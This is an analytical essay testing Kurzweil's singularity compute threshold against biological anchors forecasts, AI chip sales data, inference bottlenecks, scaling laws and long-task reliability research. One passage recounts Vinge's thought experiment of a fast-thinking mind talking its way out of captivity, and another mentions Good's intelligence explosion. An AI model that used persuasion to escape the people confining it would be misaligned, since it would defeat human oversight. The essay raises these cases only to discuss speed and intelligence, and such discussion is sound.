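Kurzweil gives no argument for multiplying one brain's capacity by the number of people. The product is fine as a count of operations, but it can overstate or understate what humanity can do.

People duplicate one another's learning, since every child uses a good part of a brain to learn to see, walk and talk. Moravec noted that robots need not do this, because a large computer can learn a skill once and engineers can then copy the result into any number of smaller machines. So a group of machines might match much of what humanity does with far less than humanity's total computing capacity. On the other hand, people have different skills, and Carlsmith's figure is for a machine that can match a typical brain at any one task, not one that has everybody's skills at once. Ten billion copies of one program might perform as many operations as humanity but have only a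 single expert's range of skills.

The capacity required also depends on which people the machines are supposed to outdo. Epoch AI observes that 7 million digital workers are few compared with the world's workforce, which is about a hundred times larger or more, but many compared with the staff of the leading AI laboratories, which it puts at around 10,000. By Kurzweil's figures, those 10,000 people have a combined capacity of 10^20 cps, a millionth of his total for humanity. If the event is Good's intelligence explosion, the people who currently design the machines are a more relevant comparison than all of humanity, and the machines would need far less capacity to match them.

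### Biological anchors

The most developed later use of the brain as a yardstick is a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy. She estimated when somebody could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. While Kurzweil had compared all machines with all brains, Cotra used one brain to estimate the computation needed to train one system, so her forecast includes at least part of what it takes to create the software.

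Nobody knows what in biology corresponds to training, so Cotra used several candidates, or anchors, which Epoch AI summarises. One is all the computation nervous systems have performed since the first neurons evolved. Another is the computation a human brain performs from birth to the age of 32. At 10^15 FLOP/s for about 10^9 seconds, that is about 10^24 operations, although she assumed that a machine would need considerably more. Three further anchors start from a neural network with roughly the brain's processing power and use measured trends to estimate how much training it would need. They differ in how long the system must act before it gets feedback on its performance, from seconds to years.

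Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them with forecasts of chip prices, spending and algorithmic progress. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), this gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Yudkowsky thinks this approach is mistaken. He argues that when AI arrives depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be plotted on a graph. The brain's computing power is the amount evolution needed, and evolution's methods are quite unlike an engineer's. He uses energy as an analogy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. Chips and neurons use energy too differently for that prediction to make sense,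 and he thinks they use computation just as differently.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky (2021) answers that he would take watts seriously as a measure if AI improved systematically as it used more power, if it showed insect-like abilities at about an insect's level of power, and if no better measure were available. He thinks computation comes much closer to meeting these conditions. This seems right as far as prediction goes, because a measure can be useful even if the two things it compares work differently, provided that one has tracked the other.

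Karnofsky also reads the forecast more modestly than Yudkowsky does, as a soft upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive. Cotra describes an expensive, brute-force way of building it, and by the time somebody can afford that method, somebody will probably have used either it or a cheaper one. Yudkowsky replied that the date is an upper limit only if the brute-force method would succeed. He suspected that programs built like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would stop improving not far beyond its level, however much computation went into them.

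The evidence has supported Cotra and Karnofsky on that point. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander finds that AI kept improving as companies devoted more computation to it, and that no wholly new approach has replaced the one Cotra assumed. The main change he sees came around 2024, when developers began letting models use extra computation while working on an answer.

But her date now looks about twenty years too late. Cotra expected effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it has grown 10.7-fold a year. Most of the error was in algorithms, which she assumed would improve by roughly 30% a year but which improved by about 200%. When the analyst John Crox put the observed rates into a 2023 update of her model, its central date moved from 2043 to 2030.

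The estimate of the brain had little to do with this. Alexander notes that dropping every anchor except a human brain that plans over hours or days would barely change the forecast. But an error of threefold a year compounds to about 700-fold in six years. In less than nine years, it exceeds the full width of Carlsmith's plausible range for a brain, 10^13 to 10^17.

Some forecasters since Cotra have stopped using the brain for this purpose. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates the computation required for an AI programmer by extrapolating from the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can already complete. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the arrival of an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers.

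## From chips produced to machine work available

Kurzweil compares one year's production of machines with the whole stock of living brains, a mismatch that AI Impacts lists among the minor gaps in his argument. To compare all machine computation with all human computation, he needs either the total machine capacity available in a year or the amount of computing machines do that year. A chip adds to neither until somebody installs it, and even then it does little computing if it spends most of its time waiting for data.

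### Production and stock

Suppose that machines last three years and that factories make 100 units of capacity this year. If they also made 100 in each of the two previous years, the stock is 300, three times the year's production. If production has been growing 2.5-fold a year, they made 40 units last year and 16 the year before, and the stock is only 156. At the nearly fivefold growth that Kurzweil's text implies between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, the stock would be about 125. As long as production grows quickly, then, AI Impacts is right to treat production and stock as similar.

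Yearly production and the stock diverge when growth stops. If production stays at 100 for two more years after a run of 2.5-fold growth, the stock rises from 156 to 240 and then to 300. Available capacity nearly doubles, but someone watching only yearly production would see no change. Even if production fell to 50 in the first of those years, the stock would still rise to 190.

Counting the stock of chips instead of a year's production hardly affects Kurzweil's date. If production grows 2.5-fold a year, a stock 1.56 times a year's production reaches any threshold only about six months sooner. The choice would matter much more after a boom in chip-making had ended.

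### Counting the chips

Epoch AI estimates sales of the specialised chips that companies buy for AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) gave a running total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Its later *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gave totals of roughly 12 million by mid-2025 and 20 million by the end of that year. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Applied to the mid-2025 total, that growth implies a stock of about 31 million H100-equivalents, of which companies bought about 19 million in the last twelve months. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, a year's production comes to 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP/s.

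The capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next chip, Rubin, by July 2026. The total stock of computing capacity grew faster than production for a while, roughly tripling in 2025, because after the 2023 surge, each year's new chips were so numerous compared with the old ones.

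For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI starts with the company's reported revenue from AI computing. It divides this among chip models using what Nvidia tells investors, then divides each share by an estimated average price. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares the results with figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped four million chips of the H100's generation, Hopper, and three million of the next, Blackwell, not counting China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. The estimates for other companies are less direct. Google doesn't publish figures for its own AI chips, TPUs, so Epoch AI works from the revenue of Google's supplier Broadcom and the cost of the parts.

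In most of the resulting 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound, a gap equal to nine months of growth at the current rate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract chips that owners have retired, but this should have little effect while most of the stock is new.

A larger problem for the comparison with Kurzweil is that he counted spending on computation of every kind, whereas Epoch AI leaves out gaming cards, laptops and phones. If the world makes a billion phones a year and each can perform 10^13 low-precision operations per second, phones alone would add 10^22 to the year's production.

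The total also depends on numerical precision. Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by comparing how many operations they can perform on 8-bit numbers, and an H100 performs about twice as many of those as it does on 16-bit numbers. The year's production was therefore nearer 4 × 10^22 in 8-bit operations. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* notes that the usual formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room to go further. Part of the past growth in operations per second came from making each operation smaller, and manufacturers can't keep doing that for long.

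### Kurzweil's hardware forecasts

According to Kurzweil's fitted curve, $1,000 should have bought 10^16 calculations per second in about 2023. Epoch AI puts the average price of an H100 that year at about $30,700. At that price, $1,000 bought roughly 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, about 1/300 of the forecast.

Several adjustments narrow the gap, but none closes it. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so at production cost the same money would have bought four times as much computing capacity, and counting 8-bit operations doubles that figure. The shortfall is still nearly fortyfold. Newer chips offer more performance per dollar, but the curve has risen too, reaching 10^17 cps for $1,000 around the end of 2025. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip that costs roughly $43,000, performs 1.5 × 10^16 operations per second on 4-bit numbers, or 3.5 × 10^14 for $1,000. In Epoch AI's comparison of chips sold in late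 2025, Google's TPU v6e gave 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100, but that is still several hundred times below the curve.

| | Kurzweil's forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity that $1,000 buys, 2023 | 10^16 cps | 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s (H100) |
| Capacity that $1,000 buys, end of 2025 | 10^17 cps | 7.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s (average AI chip) |
| Spending in a year | $10^12 by 2030 | Close to $10^12 in 2026, for AI alone |
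| Capacity made in a year | 10^26 cps in the early 2030s | 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP/s in the year to mid-2026 |

The average in the second row is 4.5 million H100-equivalents divided by roughly $60 billion. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives the first figure for the last quarter of 2025, and the second is what buyers paid for that quarter's chips, according to Epoch AI's figures.

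Kurzweil expected improvement to keep speeding up, and his curve has capacity per dollar doubling every eleven months by 2023. The performance per dollar of AI chips has instead doubled about every two and a half years since the early 2010s. At that pace, $1,000 will buy 10^16 FLOP/s in about 2044, two decades later than he projected. AI chips have not shown the acceleration that brought his singularity date forward by seventeen or eighteen years.

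Kurzweil's forecast of spending, a trillion dollars a year by 2030, did much better and was, if anything, too low. Epoch AI expects investment in AI chips and data centres alone to approach that rate in 2026. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that five large technology companies spent $230 billion on capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier. Much of that pays for buildings, power and cabling rather than chips. Still, computing capacity has grown more because of larger budgets than because of cheaper computation, the reverse of what he described.

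A year's production is now about one five-thousandth of the 10^26 cps that he estimates for humanity. When annual production will reach that level, and a billion times that level, depends almost entirely on the growth rate.

| Growth in yearly production | Reaches 10^26 | Reaches 10^35 |
|---|---|---|
| Sixfold a year, as in 2023 | 2031 | 2042 |
| 2.5-fold a year, as since 2024 | 2035 | 2058 |
| 1.3-fold a year, from better chips alone | 2057 | 2132 |

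At the current growth rate, the machines made in a single year would match the computing capacity of all human brains a few years later than Kurzweil expected, and would reach his billionfold threshold about thirteen years late. A tenfold error in the estimate of today's production would move either date by only two and a half years.

The growth rate is much more doubtful. If chips become 1.3 times as cost-effective each year, production can grow 2.5-fold only if spending grows 1.9-fold. AI investment is already almost 1% of the world's economic output. Growing 1.9-fold a year, it would exceed the whole of today's output in about seven years, before production had reached even 10^26. The leading laboratories have been expanding their capacity about fourfold a year. Epoch AI argues that once they use most of the world's chips, they could keep up that pace only if AI dramatically accelerated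 economic growth. So unless chips start improving much faster, production can grow fast enough to meet the 2035 and 2058 dates only if much of the transformation those dates are meant to predict happens earlier.

### Who runs the chips, and for what

Epoch AI doesn't know exactly how many of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running by then. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were, and if it takes six months, about 12 million. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and had cut it to weeks by late that year. The faster production grows, the larger the share of chips still waiting to be installed. When production grows 2.5-fold a year, a six-month delay means that more than a third of all the chips ever sold are not yet running.

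Many of the chips that do run are not used for the most advanced AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the capacity used by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceX's AI division at the end of 2025. The median estimates add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, about 38% of the 16 million. Other companies used much of the rest to run smaller or freely available models, generate images and video, or choose which posts and advertisements people see.

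The leading laboratories also divide their chips between serving users and developing new models. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and split its computing that year roughly evenly between the two. If that split still held in December, OpenAI was using only about a twentieth of the world's working AI chips for research and training. This twentieth matters far more for Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, than the chips used to recommend videos.

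OpenAI's computing capacity has grown faster than the world total, rising about 17-fold in two years, partly because the company took a larger share of the available chips. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two laboratories together start with 20% of the world's capacity and expand a third faster than the world total. They reach about 80% within five years, after which they can't grow much faster than total supply. Growth in the world total can therefore understate growth at the leading laboratories for several years, then limit it, even if the world total keeps growing at the same rate.

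Few installed chips seem to be idle for lack of customers. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

### Why operations per second mismeasure hardware

Even a chip with plenty of customers may do far fewer operations than its rating suggests. Its arithmetic units can work only on numbers that have reached them, and most of a model's numbers are stored in separate memory chips. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between the two, can therefore limit how many operations the chip does.

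Language models run into this limit when they write. A model can process all the tokens of a user's request at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. But it writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read the model's weights, the numbers set in training, from memory again. They also have to read the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results from the conversation so far.

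Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with a trillion weights. At half a byte each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can read 576 terabytes a second, so it takes about 0.87 milliseconds to read all the weights once. Each token of an answer requires one such pass, so a 1,000-token answer takes 0.87 seconds for reading the weights alone. But the rack can serve many users in the same pass, so they share that reading time.

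Suppose 100 users each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000. By Epoch AI's formula, moving the data takes about 0.92 seconds and the arithmetic takes 0.15 seconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than four-fifths of the time. With about 870 users, the data movement and the arithmetic each take about 1.3 seconds, and the rack produces six times as many tokens per second as with 100, although its rated FLOP/s is the same.

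That estimate still assumes an ideal rack. When Epoch AI compared its formula with 111 real tests, it found that chips achieved about 65% of their rated computing speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth. Adjusting for this lowered its estimate for the rack from about 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000. AI chips rarely run at peak capacity, although Kurzweil counted the ability to always do so as an advantage of machines.

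Longer requests reduce output much further. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens per second in reply to requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million, a fortieth as many, in reply to requests of 128,000 tokens.

The links between chips are another limit on output. A trillion-weight model is usually spread over many chips, which must exchange partial results before any of them can continue. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and delays together to work out the trade-off between generating text quickly for each user and generating it cheaply overall. An operator can favor either speed or low cost with the same chips, so even a complete description of the hardware isn't enough to predict how much text it will produce.

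### Capacity to run agents

These limits have become more important with the spread of agents, AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. An agent may need to consult a long record of files, instructions and earlier steps each time it acts. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, while people used 1.4 trillion. Most of the agents' tokens were material they had already processed, and handling such material depends more on memory than on arithmetic.

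In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. In the standard workload, each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones to process, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026). A chip's score depends on its memory, bandwidth, links to other chips and support for low-precision numbers, as well as its arithmetic speed. Inference performance can improve much more than raw FLOP/s suggests (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

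On this index, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1. Peak 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Agent capacity per rated operation per second therefore rose about 1.8-fold, mostly because of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up half of the world's peak computing capacity but 73% of its capacity for agents. One GB300 can do eight times as much agent work as an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory.

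If the gap lasted, the choice of unit would change Kurzweil's dates considerably. A billionfold increase takes 23 years at 2.5-fold a year and less than 14 at 4.6-fold. But Li's figure covers a single year in which buyers moved to a chip generation that was an unusually large improvement, and Epoch AI expects slower growth. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier. Nvidia's next design should bring only about a 2.2-fold gain per chip over the GB300.

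Like any rating based on specifications, the index also leaves out how mature the software is and how efficiently a particular model runs. When Epoch AI tested the index with a newer model, Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted output. The index is better than FLOP/s for comparing chips that run agents, but it would be a poor guide to training because the workload is different.

Li also estimated that the memory manufacturers ship through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once with the most advanced models, or billions with efficient open ones (Epoch AI, *Economic impact of AI*, October 2026). The estimate is based on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, tests of how quickly chips serve models, and the hourly cost of running an agent.

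An estimate from computing capacity gives a similar figure for the advanced models, though perhaps by luck. If the stock of AI chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will reach about 120 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. That equals 120 million brains at Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, which is well inside Li's range, but only 12 million at Kurzweil's 10^16, which is well below it. Neither conversion would have predicted billions of agents, because the number of agents depends on how much memory and computation each model needs, which can't be inferred from a brain's speed.

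By Kurzweil's reckoning, the chips in use at the end of 2027 would have about an eight-hundredth of humanity's capacity. If they ran efficient open models, the same chips could support about as many agents as there are people. As with Epoch AI's digital workers, the number of agents doesn't show which jobs they could do, but this range still makes it hard to estimate machine work from a count of chips.

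## What extra computation buys

Someone with extra computing capacity can run an existing program faster, run more copies of it, let it work longer on each problem, or train a better one. Kurzweil's threshold doesn't distinguish between these uses, although their returns are very different. Critics of his measure usually have the first use in mind, and argue that running a program faster doesn't make it more intelligent.

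### Speed and intelligence

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter imagines a society of intelligent programs living in a simulated world on a computer that keeps getting faster. The programs' gain depends on what the extra computation speeds up.

If extra computation speeds up the programs and their simulated surroundings equally, each program has the same thoughts and sees the same things in the same order as before. Its decisions therefore don't improve, even if computing capacity rises a billionfold. The programs don't notice the change unless they can see the real world, which then seems to slow down. People watching from outside see more and more happen each second until they can no longer follow it.

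If the programs speed up but their surroundings don't, each program has more time to think between one observation and the next, so it should make better decisions. But it also gets less new information for each hour of thought, and Hutter suspects there is a limit to what anyone can work out from a fixed amount of information. A chemist who thought a thousand times faster would still have to wait for a reaction to finish. Speeding up only the surroundings gives the programs more information for each decision but less time to process it.

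The extra capacity could also run more programs. No individual program would become more intelligent, though a larger society might invent more each year. Hutter allows that the society as a whole might count as a more intelligent being, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. But he sees no clear tendency for decisions to improve as more individuals take part.

Some problems also have a limit on how well they can be solved. Tic-tac-toe's nine squares can be filled in at most 362,880 orders, so a basic computer can find perfect play almost at once, and more computation won't make it a better player. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but no computer can come close to finding it by searching every line of play to the end, so extra computation keeps helping. Hutter thinks the real world is vastly richer than chess. He doubts that humans are already close to the best possible performance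 in it, but he can't rule it out.

Chalmers assumes that an increase in speed alone is not an increase in intelligence, so a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion are logically independent. Vinge makes the same point by asking whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would reach any human insight after living a thousand years as a dog. He plainly expects that it would not. He calls a human-level mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity", and reserves "strong superhumanity" for minds that exceed ours in more than speed.

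Even a mind that is superhuman only in speed could be formidable. Vinge imagines a prisoner locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly, and expects the prisoner to talk his way out after some years of his own time. In his reply to critics, Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He thinks it would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs.

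This would take surprisingly little computing capacity by Kurzweil's standards. Five years is about 160 million seconds, so compressing 300 people's work over that time into one second needs the capacity of about 47 billion brains, only five times Kurzweil's figure for humanity. If raw speed is enough for a singularity, Chalmers's example suggests a threshold close to the combined capacity of all human brains, and a billion times that capacity looks excessive. However, the example leaves out Hutter's problem of information. The Manhattan Project's scientists spent much of those five years building plants and running experiments, which faster thought would not have shortened nearly as much.

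Speeding up Chalmers's geniuses would achieve much more than speeding up Vinge's dog, because extra speed does little for a mind that can't already do the work. Vinge adds that the result might be different if somebody "cleverly rewired" the dog's mind first. Chalmers agrees with Hutter that speed and intelligence are hard to distinguish. He suggests separating gains in speed from gains in algorithms, and treating the choice of which to call intelligence as a matter of definition.

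### Programs that improve with computation

The objection is strongest for programs that only do the same thing sooner on a faster computer. Many AI programs can use the extra computation to get better results. Hutter himself points to "anytime algorithms", which give better answers the longer they run. On a faster computer, an unchanged chess program can look further ahead in the same three minutes and choose a better move.

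In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, and by a large margin. The program that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to write down how good players understand the game. The same happened in Go about twenty years later, with programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical programs beat programs that contained hand-written knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. General methods also overtook knowledge-based ones in computer vision.

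He says this happens because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers who build their own knowledge into a program improve it within the length of a typical project, but the gains level off, and meanwhile they have neglected methods that would have improved with every new generation of machines. He names search and learning as two methods that seem to keep scaling however much computation becomes available.

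This is a serious reply to Vinge's example, because learning uses computation to rewire the dog's mind. Training changes the program, and the trained program can do things that the untrained one could not do at any speed.

Sutton's argument doesn't show that computing capacity determines intelligence. Somebody had to invent the search and learning methods he praises, and without them the extra computation would have achieved little. Two of his four examples are games, which have clear rules and an unambiguous score, and let a machine practise as much as it can use. Sutton also doesn't say how much improvement a given increase in computation brings. Even if methods that use more computation always prevail eventually, justifying Kurzweil's threshold requires some idea of how much a billionfold increase would improve results.

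### Scaling laws

Researchers have measured how much extra computation improves language models' predictions. A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5%, and a loss of 1 to about 37%, so lower is better.

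Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. When they chose the best model size for each amount of computation C, the loss followed a power law:

L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050

where C₀ is a constant. Doubling the computation multiplies the loss by 2^−0.05, or 0.966, a cut of 3.4%. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the computation, about a million. A billionfold increase divides the loss by 10^(9 × 0.05) = 10^0.45, which is only about 2.8. A model with a loss of 3 would end up at 1.06, and its typical probability for the right token would rise from 5% to about 34%.

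Here C is the total number of operations in a training run, whereas Kurzweil counts operations per second. A billionfold rise in capacity would raise C a billionfold if training runs stayed the same length and used the same share of the world's machines.

Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend bending, but noted that it had to flatten eventually, since loss cannot fall below zero. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put a floor into the formula:

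L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and training takes about 6ND operations. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited weights and training text, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next.

The same amount of training computation can produce models with quite different abilities, depending on how it is divided between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any increase in computation for larger models. But they had used the same training length and the same schedule of adjustments for every model, which made training on less text look worse than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that developers had been dividing their computation badly, and that weights and text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained a model called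 Chinchilla with the same computation as an earlier one, Gopher, but a quarter of the weights and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests, by more than seven percentage points on a broad exam of academic knowledge, and took much less computation to run.

The constants needed correcting as well. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original curve-fitting had stopped too early. Their corrected fit raises the floor from 1.69 to 1.82 and gives α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. Under their formula, Chinchilla has a loss of 1.974, only 0.157 above the floor. The next table compares a billionfold increase in computation under the old law with one under the new law, which starts from Chinchilla.

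| After a billionfold increase in computation | Kaplan and colleagues | Hoffmann and colleagues, with corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3.7 million times as many | 32,000 times as many |
| Training text | 270 times as much | 32,000 times as much |
| Loss | Falls 2.8-fold | Falls 8%, from 1.974 to 1.821 |
| Loss above the floor | No floor in the formula | Falls 40-fold |

The same increase therefore looks trivial or very large depending on whether one counts the floor. Counting only the part above the floor seems fairer, since no mind could remove the floor itself. But neither figure measures what the model could do. A drop from 1.974 to 1.821 might represent slightly better spelling or the ability to follow a difficult proof, and the formula does not distinguish between them.

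The formula is also unreliable when extrapolated that far. In a test reported in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), researchers fitted Hoffmann's formula to small training runs and used it to predict the results of runs with up to fifty times the computation. The predictions got worse as the gap widened. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local empirical models whose slopes can differ from one setting to another.

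Text is a more immediate problem. Chinchilla learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, and 32,000 times as many would be about 4.4 × 10^16, roughly as much text as if every person alive wrote forty books. When fresh text runs short, developers can train on the same text repeatedly, but a repeated token generally improves a model less than a new one. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends the scaling law to repeated text by converting reused tokens into an equivalent number of fresh ones. It distinguishes conditions in which computation, data or model size limits performance. Computing capacity is a good guide to progress only when computation is the limit.

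When the training text is fixed, the benefit of extra computation depends on the algorithm that uses it, even if computation is unlimited. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers trained several models on the same text, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the data, and combined their predictions. As they added models, the loss approached a lower limit than it did when they made a single model larger.

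### Reinforcement learning

Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. The computation used for this training has grown quickly, by more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent over 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) finding out what it buys. They mostly trained a model with eight billion weights on mathematics problems and measured how many of 1,000 unseen problems it solved. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

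share of the possible gain = 1 / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C_mid is the computation at which the model reaches half of its maximum gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, the model has 9% of the gain at a tenth of C_mid, 50% at C_mid, 91% at ten times C_mid and 99% at a hundred times. A further ten-millionfold increase, to a billion times C_mid, could add at most the remaining 1%.

This ceiling applies to one model, one set of problems and one training method, and changing any of them can move it. In one case the researchers switched to more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, and the estimated ceiling rose from 52% of problems to 61%. If the fitted curve is right, no amount of extra training by the earlier method would have reached 61%. Starting with a larger model helped even more. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover these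 experiments, notes that a much larger model overtook the eight-billion-weight one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning computation.

The researchers also found that some methods that did best with a small computing budget fell behind with a large one, which is consistent with Sutton's argument. They could often predict this by fitting a curve to early results. For their own recipe, they used the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run to predict performance over the next 50,000 accurately.

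The ceiling may matter less in practice. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the curve usually flattens only at a late stage that most training runs never reach. Before that, each doubling of computation adds about the same number of points. The paper's forecasts are highly reliable in mathematics for up to twice the computation, and less reliable in coding and planning. They can help someone plan the next training run, but they cover a far smaller increase than a billionfold one.

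### Small errors and long tasks

The gains from extra computation look small so far. Each doubling cuts the loss by a few per cent, or a pass rate rises slowly towards a ceiling. But a small gain in accuracy can make a large difference to which tasks a system can finish.

Suppose a task consists of n steps, a system gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole thing. The chance of finishing is p^n. Setting this to one half gives the length of task at which the system has even odds:

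n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

A system that is 99% reliable per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% reliability, that number rises to about 693, and at 99.99% to about 6,930. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% is less than one percentage point, so someone testing single steps might conclude that progress had stalled. But for a 500-step job, the same improvement turns a useless system into a fairly useful one.

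*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defends continued spending on computation by calculating how accurate a system must be at each step to complete longer and longer tasks. To complete tasks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps half the time, a system needs a per-step accuracy of 50%, 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. The gains in accuracy shrink with each doubling, so falling returns on short tests are compatible with exponential growth in the length of task a system can complete.

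The title overstates the case a little. Task length grows in proportion to 1/(1 − p), the inverse of the error rate per step, so it still depends on how fast errors fall as computation rises. Nobody has shown that errors per step fall in proportion to the loss above the floor. If they did, a billionfold increase in computation over Chinchilla's would lengthen tasks about 40-fold. That might be very valuable, but each extra operation would still add less than the one before. Task length can grow exponentially over time because computation and algorithmic efficiency have been growing exponentially.

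The formula also assumes that every step carries the same risk of error and that the system never corrects itself. To see what happens in practice, Sinha and colleagues devised a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

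Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But among the models that had to answer directly, even the best, a 32-billion-weight version of the open model Qwen3, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, even though knowing more did not help with this task. This is good evidence that using more computation for a bigger model can make it more reliable over many steps, an improvement that a one-step test would miss.

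The models also made more mistakes as the task went on, only partly because the record of earlier turns grew longer. When the researchers planted mistakes in that record, the models made more mistakes at turn 100. Very large models handled a long but correct record well, but they still tended to repeat the pattern of a faulty one, so increasing their size did not solve the problem. Assuming constant reliability therefore overstates how well these models perform.

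Versions of Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before answering stayed accurate at turn 100, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This reasoning uses more computation at inference because each additional step requires more operations. A second test measured the longest list of additions that a model could total correctly in a single turn at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models could not manage more than six. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, managed more than 100. Among the leading models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its result would imply about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

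How the models used the additional computation mattered as much as the amount. They improved a great deal when they reasoned for longer, but in preliminary tests, having a model answer several times in parallel and taking the majority answer brought only marginal gains. This fits Hutter's cases rather well. A model that reasons for longer while the user waits is a faster thinker in unchanged surroundings, and a vote among copies is the simplest way of adding more agents.

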